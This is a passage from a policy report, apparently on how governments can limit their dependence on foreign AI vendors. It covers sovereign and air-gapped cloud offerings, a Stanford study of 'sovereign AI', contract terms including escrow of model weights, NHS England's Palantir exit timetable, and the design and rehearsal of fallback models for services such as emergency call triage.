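Germany has planned a service of this kind for its public employees. The German software company SAP (2025) announced that its Delos Cloud would offer OpenAI's models to the public sector from 2026, using Microsoft's Azure technology. It isn't clear whether the service has started. The German security company secunet will run the American company ServiceNow's AI platform in German data centres from 2027, and the service should cover classified material, according to *Secunet betreibt ab 2027 die KI-Plattform von ServiceNow* (Seyfferth, 2026).

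A domestic operator still needs the foreign companies' software and models. Microsoft or OpenAI could withhold updates, refuse support or end the licence, and the American government could order them to do so. Without security updates, a cloud that holds police data soon becomes unsafe. The American order of June 2026 applied based on the user's nationality, not the computers' location, so using a German data centre would not have exempted a German agency. An operator with a copy of the weights could physically have kept the model running, but it would have risked losing its licence and updates.

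Singapore has chosen an arrangement that gives it more control. GovTech, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) arranged to use Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs in the customer's own data centre with no internet connection. iTnews Asia's *Singapore’s HTX deploys air-gapped cloud to enhance AI safety for public* reported that HTX, which is part of the Ministry of Home Affairs, planned to adopt the system in 2025 to support public safety operations. Google was the first company to offer a leading closed model this way. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not at the time.

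Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". It doesn't have to contact Google to keep working, so nobody can switch it off over the internet. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that staff install the software by downloading it on a connected computer, carrying it to the isolated site on a portable drive and checking its hash. New versions still come from Google, which could withhold them, refuse to repair a fault or decline to renew the licence. A buyer should find out whether the software stops when the licence expires, since it could be set to do so without a connection.

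The air-gapped system can't replace the endpoint that LionGuard uses, because a public chatbot can't call a model with no outside connection. It is better suited to police evidence and secret code. Google also sells a connected version, which runs on "dedicated Google-managed hardware" linked to the customer's local network, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. A chatbot filter could use that version, but Google would keep more control over the machines.

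### What the Stanford study found

In a study published by Stanford HAI in July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what companies sell as "sovereign AI". They reviewed public information about the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and counted only projects that met set criteria. For example, they counted an Nvidia data centre only if Nvidia or its partner called it an "AI factory". They also looked at a selection of smaller companies around the world.

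The researchers sorted the cloud products into three tiers. Tier 1 contains clouds that the American company runs itself, with extra controls over where it processes data and who can read it. Products that only promised to store data locally did not qualify. Tier 2 contains clouds with a local operator, and tier 3 contains disconnected systems, which they could not map by country because so many are secret. Outside the cloud market, they found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts the company's products to a country and sometimes helps to build data centres there.

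The main finding is that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Customers gain control over where their data is stored and sometimes over who runs the computers, but not over the underlying technology. OpenAI's customers can adapt a model to their language, but can't inspect or modify the system underneath. Customers who build everything on Nvidia's products would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to a competitor. Companies can also shelve the projects, as OpenAI did with its planned data centres in Britain.

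The study relies mostly on company announcements, and the researchers did not test the products. It is therefore good evidence of what is on sale but weaker evidence of what would happen if a vendor withdrew. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers, James Landay, consults for Google. The main finding is unflattering to those companies, which makes it more credible. The study's advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the funders better, though it is probably true for any country that wants a frontier model.

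### Contract terms for each risk

A government that accepts some dependence can use the contract to limit the damage. The table compares useful terms with the closest known offers. Large public customers may have privately obtained better terms.

| Risk | Term to ask for | Closest known offer |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | A guaranteed life for the pinned version | Microsoft sets a date at launch, normally 18 months ahead. Anthropic gives an earliest date, usually a year after release. |
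| Undisclosed change | Notice on the same day, naming the part that changed | OpenAI promises to announce changes to ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover endpoints. |
| Change of price | A cap on the yearly bill for a set amount of work | Vendors publish list prices but can raise them. |
| Loss of access | A duty to contest the order and keep other models available | Microsoft and Amazon promise to contest orders to suspend their services in Europe. |
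| Any permanent loss | Deposit of the weights with a third party | No large vendor of closed models is publicly known to accept this. |
| Difficult exit | Export of data and help with migration | Palantir accepted both in its NHS contract. |

The guaranteed life should cover the agency's own migration, which took 287 days in the earlier example with a new tender, plus time to run the old and new models side by side.

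A cap on the price per token would not stop costs from rising, because a model can use more tokens for the same work. A triage service would do better to cap the cost of a million calls and extend the cap to any replacement model. Otherwise the vendor could end the protection by retiring the old model.

A deposit of weights, often called escrow, would work like this:

1. The vendor gives an independent company an encrypted copy of the weights, the tokenizer and the software that runs the model.
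2. The contract lists the events that release the copy, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or the retirement of the model.
3. The agency checks in advance that the copy runs on hardware it can obtain.
4. If one of the events occurs, the independent company releases the copy, and the agency may use it only for the named service.

Vendors have good reasons to refuse to deposit copies of their newest models. A thief who stole a copy would have the company's most valuable product, without its safeguards. An old embedding model is a more realistic candidate. OpenAI would risk far less by depositing text-embedding-3-large, and GovTech could then keep LionGuard 2 running without retraining the classifier. One OpenAI customer has already asked the company to publish text-embedding-3-small after retiring it.

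Escrow is less useful against an order from the vendor's government. If the escrowed copy is in the vendor's home country, the government can forbid its release. If it is abroad, the vendor may have needed an export licence to send it there, and a later order could make it illegal for the vendor to help the agency run it.

The same limit applies to every term in the table. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the vendor's home government is not one of them. Courts in that country won't normally make a company break the law to keep a promise to a customer, and many contracts excuse a party in that position. A promise to contest an order is still worth having because the vendor might win, but a court case takes much longer than emergency callers can wait.

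### The break clause in the NHS contract with Palantir

The English health service's contract with the American company Palantir shows how hard it can be to use an exit right. Palantir supplies a data platform, not a model endpoint. The platform connects records that hospitals keep in different systems, which helps staff schedule operations and plan services.

NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists several protections in the contract with Palantir. NHS England committed to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend for two years and then for one year twice. It can export its data at any time, and the contract includes terms for moving data and services to another supplier. In an extreme event, NHS England can take control of the service. It owns the data model it commissioned, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on. Another supplier could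 therefore receive the data but would probably have to rebuild many of the tools.

Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the so-called break clause in NHS England's contract with Palantir is the option not to extend after the first three years. NHS England had until December 2026 to tell Palantir if it wanted to leave. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee advised the government to leave and either build its own replacement or find a British one. The committee also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

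Ministers decided in November to keep Palantir's NHS contract until 2029. The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said a new tender would start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months (Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The campaign group Foxglove, which opposes Palantir's role in the NHS, argues that the extension looks like the lock-in it had warned about (Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

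The dates partly support Foxglove. To finish an 18-month tender before March 2027, the government would have had to start by September 2025, nine months before the committee gave its advice. By June 2026, it could leave on time only by skipping the normal tender or doing without the platform for a while. Ministers may also have wanted to keep the platform for its benefits, so the extension doesn't prove they had no choice.

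The new timetable is also tight. If the two-year extension ends in March 2029, a tender that starts in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, leaving about two months to move as many as 240 NHS organisations. A tender that starts after September 2027 would finish after the extension ended. The government could then use one of the one-year options, which would break its promise to leave in 2029.

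NHS England describes its exit planning as robust and tests each year whether it can recover the Federated Data Platform (FDP) after an outage. Shabad, in *The FDP’s murky accountability arrangements need clarifying*, criticises the lack of a tested exit plan. Both could be right, because a recovery test shows that Palantir's platform can restart, not that another company's could replace it. A public body that relies on a company's hosted AI model should also test whether a replacement would work.

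### Building and rehearsing a fallback

A fallback should not be likely to fail for the same reason as the main model. A single order could shut off two American endpoints, so the fallback should be a model from another country or an open-weight model running on the agency's own computers. It also shouldn't rely on the same cloud account or embedding model as the main system.

The agency should test both models on the same cases. Suppose it has recordings of 1,000 urgent calls. The main model misses 30 and the fallback misses 45, including 20 that both miss. If *b* is the number that only the fallback misses (25), *c* is the number that only the main model misses (10) and *n* is the number of calls, the fallback's extra miss rate and its 95% margin of error are

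(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 1.5 percentage points

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The fallback is therefore worse by between 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points. If the agency had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 calls and got the same miss rates, the margin of error would have been about 1.7 points, too wide to show that the fallback was worse. By testing both models on the same calls, the agency also found 20 calls that both missed, which it can study to learn what its dispatchers need to listen for.

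For a call triage system, the switch could work as follows:

1. The program gives the main model two seconds to answer.
2. After three failures in a row, it sends every request to the fallback, with the cut-off that the agency has set for that model.
3. If the fallback fails too, the screen tells dispatchers that they are working without AI.
4. An engineer switches back only after the main model has passed the agency's test cases again, because it may have changed while it was away, as Fable 5 had.

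The first caller affected would wait about six seconds for an AI assessment, but the dispatcher can keep asking questions during that time. A gradual decline in quality won't trigger the switch to the fallback system, so the agency also needs to run its test cases regularly and decide in advance how many misses are too many.

A fallback can break without anyone noticing, for instance because a password has expired or an engineer has changed the format of the main model's input. If such faults occur at random, λ times a year on average, and stay hidden until the next rehearsal, the share of time that the fallback is broken is

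1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

where τ is the time between rehearsals in years. With one hidden fault a year, an agency that rehearses annually has a fallback that is broken 37% of the time. Monthly rehearsals reduce this to about 4%. The agency can do even better by always sending a small share of live requests to the fallback, which reveals most faults within minutes. It still needs occasional full rehearsals, because a server that handles 5% of the traffic easily may fail when it receives all of it.

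A manual fallback needs enough dispatchers, and they need regular practice. If a service takes 2,740 calls a day and each takes 30 seconds longer without AI, the service needs almost 23 more dispatcher hours a day, or about three extra eight-hour shifts. A service that has cut those hours has no working manual mode, even if its written plan includes one. Dispatchers should also work some ordinary shifts without the AI so that they don't forget how to handle calls manually.

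### Choosing a response for each service

How long a system can be down determines whether its fallback must already be running. How much quality it can lose limits which models can serve as the fallback, and the sensitivity of its data limits where those models can run. The entries below are rough judgements for a typical agency, and each agency should replace them with its own measurements.

| Function | Tolerable interruption | Acceptable loss of quality | Sensitivity of data | Response |
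|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filter | Minutes, or days if the chatbot can close | Small, if people can still reach staff | Medium, because users may type personal details | Keep the foreign model, run an open-weight filter as a fallback, and stop the chatbot if both fail. |
| Call triage | Seconds | Almost none for urgent calls | High: health and addresses | Let dispatchers decide, remove identifying details before using a foreign model, and keep a local fallback running. |
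| Police analysis | Days for most cases, hours for an urgent one | Moderate, if officers check the results | Very high: evidence, victims and informants | Use an open-weight model or a disconnected closed one, with officers as the manual mode. |
| Cyber defence | Days for routine scans, minutes or hours during an attack | Small, because attackers may find what a weaker model misses | Very high for unrepaired flaws, low for public code | Use the best foreign model on less sensitive code and an open-weight model on secret systems. |

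Most governments have little reason to go without a fallback for a chatbot filter, because the $5,000-a-year server in the earlier example is a small expense for a national chatbot. Singapore could use LionGuard 2-lite or a fine-tuned LlamaGuard as the fallback, once GovTech had tested it in all four languages.

Triage is the hardest case because it involves sensitive data and allows almost no delay or error. If a local model does as well as the foreign one on recorded calls, the service could use it as the main model and avoid sending callers' details abroad. Otherwise the service would do better to keep the local model as the fallback.

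Police forces can usually wait for a model to come back, so they have less need for two models running at once. A detective searching seized phones can go back to keyword searches for a few days. But a kidnapping is urgent, and a force that expects to use AI in such cases should keep a second model ready on its own computers.

A cyber team that splits its code scanning between a foreign model and an open-weight one uses the open-weight model every day, so that model can take over the rest of the scanning if the team loses access to the foreign one. The team should expect the open-weight model to miss some flaws, and could compensate by having people review the most exposed systems first.
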